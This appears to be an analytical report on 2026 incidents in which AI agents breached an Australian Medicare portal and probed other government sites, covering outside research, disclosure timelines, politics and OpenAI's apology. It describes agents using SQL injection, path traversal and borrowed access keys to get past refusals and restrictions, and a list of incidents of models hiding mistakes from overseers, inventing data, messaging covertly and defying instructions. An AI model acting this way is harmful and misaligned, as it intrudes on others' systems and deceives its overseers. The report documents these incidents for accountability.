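Independent evidence supports OpenAI's account of the Institute. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, reports traces of agents trying to exploit the Institute's chart servers on 20 and 21 June. The study found no sign that the attempts had worked.

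According to Information Age's timeline, the agent in the Medicare run tried the Institute before the portal, but these traces date from a day or more after the portal breach. Unless one of the dates is wrong, agents tried to get past the Institute's controls at least twice, probably in separate runs. OpenAI's wording also suggests separate runs, since it attributes the Medicare access to "an OpenAI model" and the activity at the Institute to "OpenAI agents".

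### Four, five or six sites

The published totals differ mainly because news outlets have counted different things. When Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, he said that agents had tried to hack four government websites and had succeeded at one, according to the Ukrainian news report *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти* (Сизов, 2026). The same day, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) described the three besides Medicare as "potentially compromised". Five days later, after OpenAI had named the agencies, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted the same four as accessed.

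OpenAI found another case on 29 September, as the Australian press was reporting its apology. In June, an agent had entered a New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service web application that holds historical information and data on fires. OpenAI told the state on 1 October, and the Premier's Department announced the breach the next day. Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026) reported the department's statement that investigators had found no unauthorised access to personal information. "Second" here means the second in New South Wales, after the breach of the crime statistics bureau.

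According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), the parks application was the fifth Australian system to be named, but the Guardian called it the sixth government website that OpenAI had notified since September. Both counts include the parks application, so one site in the Guardian's total remains unnamed. OpenAI may have notified an agency that has not come forward, or the Guardian may have counted two websites belonging to one agency.

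Reports also disagree about whether the fire data was public. The Guardian described it as non-public, while Geelan (2026), in *Another AI hack as Altman's OpenAI steals NSW government data*, wrote that the agent had accessed "public information", which seems inconsistent with "steals" in the headline. An application can hold both kinds of data. Nobody has explained how the agent got in, so the entry could have been as intrusive as the one at the Medicare portal or as mild as the one at the crime map.

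### What outside researchers found

Working without OpenAI's logs, Cable and colleagues searched the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that visits a web address on a user's behalf and reports what it finds. People normally use it to check suspicious links, but an agent with restricted internet access can submit the address of a page it can't open and read the contents in the report. The researchers picked out scans that looked like an agent searching for a particular fact, and released a dataset of about 30,000 possible cases from November 2025 to September 2026.

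The earliest case the researchers are fairly confident about dates from 6 March 2026, more than three months before the Medicare breach. An agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. When a plain request failed, it tried an online tool that extracts a page's text, and when that failed too, it submitted a web address with a small program written into it. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used this last technique. The researchers also found cruder lookups from November 2025, about theme parks and Thai government data, but they are less sure that the same agents made them.

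In three cases the agents went further and tried to exploit security flaws. Their targets were the Institute, the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, and Data USA, a site that presents American public statistics, on 28 May. At the library they tried SQL injection (injection aimed at a database) and path traversal, which alters a file's address to reach files outside the public folder. They sent only a few of these requests in each case, and none appears to have worked.

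A week later the same group published a follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), which added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in the same way. It includes a case closely resembling the Medicare breach, in which agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site with data on civil rights in schools. This happened on 17 June, the day before the portal breach. In one request, the agents entered "1 OR 1=1" where the site expected a state's number. If a site passes this text to its database unchecked, the database returns every row, because it looks for rows where the state is 1 or 1 equals 1, and the second condition is always true. The attempt failed, and the department observed no impact on its services.

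The agents' requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of search problems that Google published for testing AI models. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment, so the agents had no obvious reason to attack anything. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning "oai", and almost all of those used the settings that the question calls for. Anyone could have added the tag, but together with the timing it makes OpenAI the likely source. In both cases, agents with a statistics question put instructions into a public website's input. The attempt failed at the Department of Education and worked at the Medicare portal, which may have had more to do with the websites than with the agents.

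Cable and colleagues found another failed attempt at Library and Archives Canada, where agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Of 899 requests, 13 carried text designed to exploit a flaw. The researchers don't confidently attribute these to OpenAI. They also list many American government sites that agents probed aggressively without trying to hack them, including those of the White House, the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports heavy traffic to a United Nations site, though a scan only shows that somebody asked urlquery.net to visit a page.

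This method can miss a lot, because the researchers see only requests that passed through a public intermediary. They would find no trace of an agent that connected directly to a server or made its scans private. Their three cases from urlquery.net do not include the Medicare portal, the one Australian system where an agent is known to have run commands. Their failure to find a successful hack is therefore weak evidence that there were none besides the Medicare breach.

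It is also hard to establish which attempts came from OpenAI's agents. The researchers tie those on the Institute and Data USA to OpenAI because the targets, tactics and timing match those of a group of agents that had left messages on a wiki, and OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. They make no such link for the University of New Mexico. Reuters found that several groups of investigators had counted different numbers of affected websites, all above ten, and it could not verify each claim. Some had traced activity to Microsoft's cloud servers, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies.

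### Probes, failed attempts and entries

A probe tests how a site responds, or uses it in ways its owner did not intend, without trying to get past a restriction. Entering 999 as the number of a state is a probe. In a failed attempt, the agent sends a request to get past a restriction but doesn't succeed. In a successful entry, the agent gets material or functions that the owner does not offer to the public. The table sorts the cases into these categories on the evidence so far.

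| System | When (2026) | What agents did | Main source | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSW crime statistics bureau | June | Got configuration and logs through the public map tool | OpenAI, in Gibson | Entry, apparently without defeating a barrier |
| Victorian Agency for Health Information | June | Queried the reporting system with an exposed key | OpenAI, in Gibson | Entry, if the key was not meant for the public |
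| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June | Downloaded public data; tried to bypass controls | OpenAI, in Gibson; Cable and colleagues | Failed attempt |
| NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service | June | Entered an application with fire data | NSW Premier's Department, in Xinhua | Entry, method unknown |
| University of New Mexico library | 25–26 May | Tried SQL injection and path traversal | Cable and colleagues | Failed attempt, not tied to OpenAI |
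| Data USA | 28 May | Tried to exploit flaws | Cable and colleagues | Failed attempt |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Tried SQL injection | Cable and colleagues | Failed attempt |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May, 9 June | Sent 13 requests with attack text | Cable and colleagues | Failed attempt, not confidently tied to OpenAI |
| White House, Department of Justice and others | Various | Used sites aggressively or against their policies | Cable and colleagues | Probe |

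Albanese's count of one success in four is correct if success means exploiting a flaw to get in, as the agent did at the Medicare portal. If it means obtaining anything the owner had not made available, there may have been three successes among the original four systems, and four among the five now named.

An FBI crime statistics website does not fit the classes neatly. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported that agents had searched the web for other people's access keys and used them to pull data from the site. The researchers who found this stressed that the data was public and the agents had only got round restrictions on bots, though they did so with keys that weren't theirs. The agents also wrote one of the keys into a public log on Vanderbilt University's website, which made a small leak worse.

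### OpenAI's search of its own records

OpenAI is reviewing records that outsiders can't see, which total 50 petabytes, or about 50 million gigabytes. The company estimates that one person reading nonstop would need about 66 million years to read that much plain text. It therefore uses AI to search the records, working back month by month. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, put the cost at more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month. OpenAI plans to use more computing power for the review.

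By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, not all of which were necessarily breached. According to Bot Mutiny, the company sends a notice when its models' activity exposes a possible vulnerability, even if the information may have been public all along. Often only the organisation can tell whether an agent saw something it shouldn't have.

OpenAI may not yet have found every system the agents entered, in Australia or elsewhere. It found the parks case about six weeks after its review had turned up the other four systems, even though that case dates from June, the same month as the Medicare breach. The company expects to find more cases, and Kwon told the parliamentary committee on 6 October that it would notify anyone else affected "promptly and directly", Bot Mutiny reported.

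OpenAI is searching for runs in which a model changed a website or took actions involving passwords, API access or other sensitive credentials. Those criteria should catch incidents like the Medicare breach, where the agent wrote a file, and the Victorian case, where agents used a key. They could miss an agent that read a non-public file through a badly protected web address without changing anything or needing a password.

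## How long it took to tell Australia

By 12 August, OpenAI knew that one of its agents had been inside the Medicare portal. It took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, and Albanese told the public two weeks after that. Most of the exact dates come from the emails and text messages that Gallagher tabled in parliament on 23 November, at the request of Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia.

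### The dates in Australian time

The table follows Information Age's timeline of the tabled documents. All times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. The 22 September entry comes from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Since the previous entry | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal | – | 0 |
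| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 days | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff first see the email | 35½ hours | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff start checking whether the flaw is real | 3 days | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate | 1 day | 88 |
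| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 4 days | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 3 days | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the breach public | 2 days | 97 |

Press reports, including a Novaknown headline and a Bot Mutiny article, often give the gap between the breach and the email as 84 days. That figure mixes two time zones, counting from the date of the breach in California (18 June) to the date of the email in Australia (10 September). In either time zone alone the gap is 83 days, because OpenAI sent the email at 9.42 am on 9 September, San Francisco time. The extra day doesn't affect whether the notice was late.

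### Where the 97 days went

For the first 54 days (56% of the total), neither organisation noticed anything. OpenAI then knew about the breach for 29 days (30%) without telling Australia. The last 14 days (14%) passed between the email's arrival and Albanese's press conference.

The breach went unnoticed for at most 54 days. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, so staff may have spotted it earlier, in which case some of those days count towards the company's delay in telling Australia. The time before OpenAI noticed reflects worse on its monitoring than on its honesty, because it couldn't report a breach it didn't know about. The breach could have gone unnoticed for much longer, since OpenAI began reviewing its old runs only because of the Hugging Face incident in July. According to Information Age, Kwon agreed at the October hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI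 had not emailed the agency. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. If so, OpenAI should notice a repeat within hours.

OpenAI's own delay is harder to excuse. Its mid-August review had identified activity at all four Australian bodies named in its apology. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day Albanese went public. The order roughly matches how serious the cases were, which suggests that OpenAI was ranking them, but it took four weeks to report even the worst one.

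OpenAI also had more direct ways to reach the Australian government than a public mailbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September. Marles later said that Altman had not mentioned the incident. Altman may not have known about it, or may have assumed that the security team was dealing with it. But with that level of access, OpenAI could have found a senior official to call.

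The government lost time as well. The agency's security operations centre never closes, but The Guardian reported that staff checked the inbox once a day. With daily checks, an email should wait about 24 hours at most, but this one waited 35½. Thursday's check must have missed the email, been skipped or taken place before 2.42 am.

Staff opened the email on a Friday afternoon and began their "initial validation" on Monday. That day the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a possible flaw. Work to repair the site and strengthen its defences began before analysts had finished checking the report. Bot Mutiny wrote in early October that nobody had explained why Services Australia took five days to pass the notice on to the Directorate. The tabled documents explain most of the delay. The email sat unread for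 a day and a half, a weekend followed, and staff then wanted to be sure the flaw existed.

The news took about four more days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. A flaw in a statistics website would not normally concern a prime minister, but the Coordinator and the Institute exist to deal with cases like an AI agent's breach of a federal agency, so both should have heard as soon as staff confirmed the flaw. The public heard five days after the Prime Minister's office. That delay is easier to defend, since a government has good reason to secure a website before announcing that strangers can run commands on it.

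If the Guardian's date is right, the worst lapse on the Australian side was waiting until 22 September to contact OpenAI. After opening the company's email, which offered a briefing and supporting evidence, Services Australia investigated the intrusion for 11 days without questioning the only organisation that had a full log of it.

### What OpenAI wrote

*Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization* (Landymore, 2026) reprints passages from OpenAI's five-paragraph email. OpenAI began by "notifying you of a security vulnerability" that it had found while reviewing its model's activity. It then described how the model had got in, what it had read and the test file it had created, and said it had found no evidence of, among other things, access to patients' records. It recommended that the team responsible for the portal investigate the flaw and work out how to prevent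 it. The email was signed "Best, OpenAI Security Team". Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI named the affected statistics page and a report in CSV, a simple spreadsheet format, which would have helped staff find the flaw.

Landymore compared OpenAI's message to a burglar's letter assuring a family that he stole nothing and suggesting that they change the locks. The comparison is unfair about motive, but the wording is odd in a similar way. OpenAI began with a defect in Services Australia's software and only later said that its own model had used the defect on a live government server. In the passages Landymore quotes, OpenAI does not apologise or call the access unauthorised.

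OpenAI added to the problem by sending the email to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency's staff handled it as a tip. They "triaged" it, set out to confirm "that the vulnerability is valid", and told executives about "a potential vulnerability". A security team handles a stranger's bug report much like this, but it would normally move faster on hearing that someone had already been running commands on its server. The email included that information, so the staff share the blame for missing its significance, but OpenAI had made it easy to miss.

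On 8 October, Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email notifying the Australian government of the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI, Avustralya hükümetine yapay zeka tarafından hacklediğini bildiren maili yapay zeka ile* reports that the company admitted this after one of its executives had told the parliamentary committee that he did not believe AI had been used. Stoian's *Ironia OpenAI* (2026) describes one robot breaking into the servers and another writing the "apology email", but the email was a notification, and a person may have written part of it.

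Drafting an email with AI is ordinary, and it does no harm if someone who knows the facts checks the result. The wrong answer to parliament is more serious, because the executive OpenAI had sent to Australia to explain its handling of the breach did not know how the company had written its only notice to the victim.

### A flaw report or a breach notice

By established custom, a security researcher who finds a flaw writes to the address the owner has published for such reports, explains how to reproduce the problem, and keeps quiet while the owner fixes it, commonly for up to 90 days. The researcher is doing the owner a favour. Owners get many of these reports and plenty are mistaken, so it is reasonable to check the inbox daily and then take a few days to validate them.

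In a breach notice, an organisation tells a victim that its own people or systems have been inside the victim's computers. Criminals rarely send one, so the custom comes mainly from legitimate work such as penetration testing, where a hired tester may stray onto a machine that the client never agreed to include. A good tester then stops, phones a named person at once, and hands over the times, network addresses and commands involved. The owner has to find out what happened on its machine while the traces are still there, and then repair the flaw.

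OpenAI reported the breach as a flaw, although its agent had used that flaw on a live server. Services Australia therefore needed to search for damage as well as repair the form, and only OpenAI could tell it exactly when to look and what to look for. Delay makes such a search harder because many servers delete or overwrite their old logs. Any traces were almost 12 weeks old by the time the email arrived.

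OpenAI had the agent's log, and its email shows that it already knew this had not been an ordinary visit. That weakens the best defence of the flaw report, which starts from Martin's suggestion that the agent may only have gone where the site sent it. If so, the useful news for Services Australia was that its website was badly set up, and the tip inbox was the right place to report that. There was also no sign of an intruder still on the server, so the agency did not face the usual kind of emergency.

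Even as a flaw report, the email was late. By custom, an owner gets time to make repairs after hearing about a flaw, but that is no reason for the finder to delay the report, because someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime. A hobbyist who found it on 12 August would probably have reported it that week.

OpenAI could easily have both emailed the inbox and phoned the agency's head of security or the Directorate. The inbox was a sensible place to send the technical details, since the people who repair the website read it, and a call would have made sure that someone treated the matter as a breach. Kwon more or less accepted this in October, when he told the committee that OpenAI had learned to go through "all the right channels" so that several parts of a government know what is happening.

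### Whether OpenAI had good reason to wait

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. The company gave a similar reason in its September apology, saying it had aimed to provide a full account and needed time to investigate.

This argument has some merit. Even a false alarm takes work to investigate, and Services Australia's analysts worked overnight on this report. OpenAI was also handling many other cases, and by October it was using about 7,000 GPUs (the processors that run AI models) to go through its records. Some apparent intrusions turn out to be harmless, like the downloads from the Institute of Health and Welfare. If OpenAI had written to every website owner as soon as its search flagged something, many of those warnings would have been wrong, and the owners would have learned to ignore them.

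But the volume of records mostly explains why OpenAI took so long to find the breach. Searching billions of runs is slow, whereas reading the log of one run, once it is found, should take a person hours or perhaps a few days. The security team had documented the case by 12 August, so it presumably knew by then which server was involved and roughly what the agent had done there. Staff may well have had many other cases to handle, but one in which an agent ran commands on a national health payments agency's server should have been among the first.

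The wait did not make the notice reliable either. OpenAI's later statement, reprinted by Gibson, shows that after four weeks of checking, its email was still either wrong or unclear about credentials, which a server's owner would want to know about more than almost anything else. A short warning in August, with corrections as staff learned more, would have been at least as accurate and much more useful.

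How much harm the delay did depends on whether anyone else used the flaw in those weeks, which is not publicly known. Services Australia confirmed the flaw five days after OpenAI sent the email, despite the missed inbox check and the weekend. If OpenAI had written on 13 August and the agency had taken the same time, it would have confirmed the flaw on 18 August, four weeks earlier than it did.

Calling at the first sign of trouble would have been too hasty, since somebody has to read the log and rule out a mistake. A day or two is probably enough for that when the log shows commands running on another organisation's server. A week or two would have been more understandable for the crime map and the Victorian access key, because OpenAI could not be sure what the owners meant to be public. Kwon now says it is "better to inform even with partial information", and the government is considering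 making such reports compulsory.

### Six other incidents, published in mid-September

The tabled documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. An announcement could have drawn attackers to the portal before the agency had secured it, and ministers would have had to explain why Australians were learning about a breach of a Medicare website from an American company's blog.

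The fear was not far-fetched. Around 17 September, a week after its email and about two days before the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with its first six incidents. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes them:

- A model in training left notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans. This happened 27 times.
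- Another model left itself notes about hiding mistakes from the person overseeing it.
- A model that couldn't find earnings figures for a county in California used exposed credentials without permission, still failed, and invented the data.
- A model that had solved a question with its own code uploaded a file to the web so that it would have something to cite.
- Agents used an internal software store as a message board to exchange progress and ask for help.
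- Agents that had been told to use only local files uploaded files to public websites to share them with each other.

The Medicare breach was not on the list, although it would have fitted well. The California case began in almost the same way, when a model could not find the answer to a routine question about public statistics. The Medicare agent went further and ran commands on a government's server, which was arguably more serious than anything on the list.

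OpenAI does not appear to have explained the omission. It had a good reason not to name the portal, because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only about two days earlier and publishing the details could have helped others exploit it. The victim of a breach should also have some say in when the public finds out. But OpenAI could have described the incident without naming the website or the country, or mentioned that it was notifying organisations about more serious cases and would publish those later. It had promised more transparency when it launched the framework, yet anyone who read the six reports that week would have had little reason to suspect that OpenAI was also writing to governments about their servers.

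OpenAI broke no rule by leaving the case out, since the framework is voluntary and OpenAI decides what goes into it. The company had adopted it because outsiders kept revealing its incidents before it did. In July, Hugging Face announced that it had been breached five days before OpenAI confirmed its own involvement. Earlier in September, researchers and journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents were using a German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI responded by promising the framework. OpenAI did tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach before anyone else had noticed it, but the public again heard from someone else first. OpenAI published its detailed account five days after Albanese's press conference.

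## Albanese's accusation and OpenAI's apology

Albanese disclosed the breach on Wednesday 23 September (Thursday in Australia) in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. Earlier that day he had spoken by phone to Sam Altman, who was also in New York to brief the UN Security Council.

### Three complaints

Albanese used the word "unacceptable" about more than one thing, and his complaints differ in strength.

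Albanese complained about the intrusion itself. In the Prime Minister of Australia's transcript, he described an agent that met refusals and "didn't accept no for an answer". He did not accuse OpenAI of ordering the intrusion.

He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. This was his best-supported charge, since OpenAI had known about the breach for at least four weeks before it wrote to anyone in Australia.

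Albanese's remaining complaint was that OpenAI had emailed "just the public mailbox". When a reporter asked whether he objected to the delay or to the manner of the notice, he said both. Another reporter asked how long the government had taken to get the email out of the mailbox. Albanese didn't answer the question, and replied instead that Services Australia had reported the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September. It had taken about a day and a half, and saying so would hardly have hurt him. But the agency's slow start weakens his complaint a little, because OpenAI's choice of inbox explains only part of the time lost.

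The public account of the call with Altman comes from Albanese, who said he had expressed "extreme concern" about the incident and disappointment at the delay. He began to describe Altman's reply about the mailbox ("He accepted that that was –") before a reporter interrupted. Altman had apparently conceded something in private several days before OpenAI's public apology. Albanese also told reporters that OpenAI knew it needed "better protocols", according to The Queenslander's *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026).

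Earlier that week, Albanese had urged other countries at the United Nations to adopt AI safeguards. He said he had argued there, much as he had at Sydney University in July, that AI offers large gains in productivity, health and science but needs "guardrails". US President Donald Trump was arguing the opposite, calling fears about AI a "hoax". At the press conference, Albanese cited the breach as an example of why Australia was writing AI standards into law and said that "humans must remain in control".

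### The taskforce, the forensic work and the police

The taskforce that Albanese announced had to assess whether existing government processes could handle cyber incidents caused by AI. It also had to consider new laws, possible action by law enforcement and ways to prevent a repeat. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, and Katy Gallagher were to release its terms of reference that morning in Australia.

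Services Australia was a member of the taskforce, which made sense because it ran the portal and knew the system best. But the taskforce was partly reviewing one of its own members, because the agency's handling of OpenAI's email was one of the processes in question.

The Australian Signals Directorate was helping with the forensic investigation, which had to establish what the agent had done in the portal and which other government systems it had affected. The second task was harder because the Directorate needed to know which servers to examine, and the other three cases known at the time had come from OpenAI's records.

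Marles struck a different tone from Albanese, calling the delay "utterly unacceptable" but assuring Australians that the impact was "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). These statements are consistent, since even a breach that does little damage can warrant prompt notification. But Marles went too far when he said that the system "has not been in any way compromised". Services Australia had confirmed the flaw nine days earlier, and OpenAI's email had described its model making the server carry out instructions, which most security engineers would call a compromise. Albanese had been more careful, ruling out only a "broader compromise" of the agency's network on the evidence so far.

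Albanese said the government would take urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence before any referral to the Australian Federal Police. Five days later, the government was ready to pursue criminal charges if it could, but had yet to work out who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Getting advice first was reasonable because police normally investigate a person or company suspected of a particular crime, and here both the crime and the suspect were uncertain. The government was still considering the legal position at the October hearing, and the question remained open in November.

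By 29 September the government had begun moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms, and by early October it was reviewing its IT and cyber security systems more widely.

### The opposition and the crossbench

Andrew Hastie, an MP from the opposition Liberal-National Coalition, questioned OpenAI's Jason Kwon at the October hearing. According to Pearlman, Hastie asked for a 60-second "elevator pitch" to persuade Australian parents and workers of the benefits of AI and of working with the big AI companies. This was an easy question for a company whose agent had broken into a government server, and it let Kwon finish on scientific breakthroughs and climate change. Hastie may have meant it as a sceptical challenge to justify the industry's presence.

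The chair, Labor's Jo Briskey, was harsher, repeating Marles's phrase "utterly unacceptable".

Senator Fatima Payman, a crossbencher (a member of neither the government nor the main opposition), focused on the government. Albanese had said in New York that he and his office learned of the breach "on the weekend". That was accurate, but correspondence tabled at Payman's request showed that the news had taken nine days to reach his office.

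Hastie and Payman each spoke for themselves, so their comments don't show what the Coalition or the rest of the crossbench thought of Albanese's handling of the affair.

### From a short statement to an apology

OpenAI first replied publicly on the day of the press conference, mostly to reassure people about patient records. That answered the question most Australians probably had, but Albanese had complained about other things.

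OpenAI replied more fully in *How we will do better for Australia*, dated 28 September in the United States and published on 29 September Australian time. The company apologised for the access and said it "also should have handled our response better", so it accepted the substance of all three complaints. It also gave Australians facts that its first statement had left out, including the credentials and the activity at three other agencies.

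The post is weaker on what taking responsibility would involve. OpenAI wrote that one way it intended to "take accountability" was to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents. This could be useful, but it would also give OpenAI a say in the rules it will have to follow. OpenAI also called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and an "emerging global challenge". Although the agent's role was new, OpenAI didn't need a global effort to meet the long-standing obligation to tell the owner of a server that you have been inside it.

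OpenAI wrote that it had already tightened its research safeguards and would give the affected agencies dedicated support. It also promised to help strengthen the cyber defences of Australian governments and businesses through Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, its US$1 billion global fund, which had so far operated mainly in the United States. Stanciuc and the Queenslander both say this help would come as credits, presumably for OpenAI's own products, though some headlines made it sound like a cash grant.

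OpenAI's last large pledge was an Australian task force, separate from the government's. It is an advisory panel of local experts from outside the company. The Straits Times called it a "local response task force", but its role is to give advice, not to respond to breaches. OpenAI asked it to recommend, before the end of 2026, better rules for reporting such incidents and ways to secure government systems.

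Albanese welcomed the post, telling reporters in Adelaide that OpenAI had been "constructive and open". Less than a week earlier, he had complained of its silence. He may have been describing the company's clearly improved conduct since his call with Altman.

### Kwon's evidence

The head of the parliamentary inquiry had called on the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer, to appear in person (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). A day later, Stan reported that neither would attend (*Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, 2026). OpenAI sent Kwon instead.

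Pearlman thought Kwon was senior enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but noted that Altman would have drawn far more coverage. Altman was also the only person who could have told the committee whether he knew about the breach when he met Marles in September. Kwon made a short apology to the media before the hearing and took no questions.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. The company was also reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and would add monitoring while new models were in training.

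Kwon said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to improving alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) had risen to a "low double-digit percentage", according to Information Age. This would be a very large commitment for a company of OpenAI's size. But he didn't give the earlier share, and the figure depends heavily on what the company counts as alignment work.

Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, because other people might send agents to break in on purpose. The advice is sound, as Services Australia's form shows, but it was awkward coming from the company whose agent had exploited that form.

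OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome compulsory reporting of AI incidents. They conceded little by supporting it, because the government was already expected to introduce it.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to apologise. It is helping to build a massive data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), and public opinion of AI was already poor before the breach became public. In a JWS Research survey from August, which Pearlman cites, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

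### "Not authorised" and "not directed"

Kwon's opening statement reused much of the post, including the line about handling the response better, but changed "not authorised to" to "not directed to". OpenAI released the statement before the hearing, so the change wasn't a slip of the tongue. Since so much of the other text was kept, somebody probably chose the new word deliberately.

OpenAI concedes more with "not authorised", because Albanese's main complaint about the intrusion is that the website's owner had not given permission. Later in the post, in a passage that Gibson reprints, OpenAI writes that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". Here the company is referring to its own permission and admitting that the model exceeded it.

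"Not directed" means only that nobody at OpenAI told the models to do it. A courier can normally choose her own route without direction from her employer. If she cuts through a locked yard, her employer can truthfully say that it never directed her there, but she still lacked the owner's permission. Kwon's wording doesn't address whether the models had permission from the portal's owner.

His next sentence, "That should not have happened", narrowed the difference. Later in the hearing he described the breach as an accident in which an agent did things "that were not intended". Across his evidence, he apologised for a bad outcome and a bad response, but he said less about trespass than is in the post.

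Legal caution is an obvious explanation for Kwon's narrower admission, since permission tends to matter in laws against computer intrusion and the government was taking advice on possible offences. But Albanese had announced this on 24 September, so OpenAI already had the same reason for caution when it used the words "not authorised" in its post days later. Kwon's statement didn't retract the post, so the fuller admission still stands.

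### The pledges by December 2026

By early December, OpenAI had clearly kept its pledge to send Kwon. The table shows the status of each main commitment.

| Commitment | Made | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Send Kwon to the parliamentary committee | 28 September | Done on 6 October |
| Restrict networks, expand monitoring and block live internet access | 28 September, as already done | Reported by OpenAI |
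| Give the affected agencies dedicated support | 28 September | Unconfirmed |
| Provide credits for cyber defence | 28 September | Unconfirmed, with no Australian amount reported |
| Set up a panel of Australian experts to make recommendations | 28 September | Recommendations due by the end of the year; progress unconfirmed |
| Tell affected parties promptly and directly | 6 October | One encouraging case, from just before the promise |
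| Review agents' activity back to November 2025 | 6 October | Under way in October; completion unconfirmed |

The unconfirmed promises were not necessarily broken. An agency receiving help with its security has little reason to publicize it, and the panel still had most of December to report.

OpenAI repeated in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. If the same rule covers evaluation runs, it should prevent another breach like the Medicare one more reliably than any promise about notification, because agents would be unable to reach government websites.

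OpenAI told New South Wales about the breach of the state's parks application two days after finding it, compared with at least 29 days for the Medicare breach. The faster notice is encouraging, but OpenAI handled the parks case in the same week as its apology, while the Australian press was watching closely. A breach found during a period of less press attention would be a better test of how quickly OpenAI reports them.

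### Politics and pressure

A reporter in New York suggested to Albanese that people might suspect he had timed the announcement to help his argument at the United Nations for limits on AI. Albanese replied that it had been a matter of "ascertaining the facts".

Some evidence supports the suspicion. Albanese had known about the breach since the weekend, including when he made his case at the United Nations. In his opening remarks to reporters, he linked it to his planned AI standards. Staff in Canberra had worried that OpenAI would go public before the government was ready, which suggests they cared about controlling the news as well as securing the portal. Information Age concluded in December that the affair had given Labor "more fuel" for AI safety legislation in 2027.

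But the policy came first. Albanese gave his Sydney University speech in July, before OpenAI documented the breach, and parliament had already set up its AI committee. The acting prime minister also called the impact "relatively minor" on the first day, which would have been unwise if the government were trying to frighten the public. Albanese used the breach to argue for a law that would deal with such breaches. That is ordinary politics and no reason to doubt his complaints, which OpenAI later accepted in substance.

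The other view is that OpenAI apologised only because Albanese had embarrassed it, and the order of events mostly supports this. OpenAI had known about the breach since August but apologised only after five days of headlines and a call for its chief executive to face parliament. But it may have been planning to give a public account anyway once Services Australia had secured the portal. OpenAI had reported the breach before anyone outside the company knew of it, so at least the notification didn't depend on public pressure.

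The best evidence that pressure influenced OpenAI is its handling of a smaller case at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI had identified its agents' activity there in mid-August and considered it too minor to require disclosure. It told the Institute on 24 September, the day Albanese's announcement led the Australian news.

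## Whether the agent was rogue or its test setup careless

Albanese blamed an agent that would not accept a refusal. Netragard, an American firm that clients pay to break into their systems, argued in *OpenAI’s Australian Medicare Breach* (2026) that the agent had not gone rogue. It blamed the victim's weak security and OpenAI's "sloppy harness".

### What the two descriptions mean

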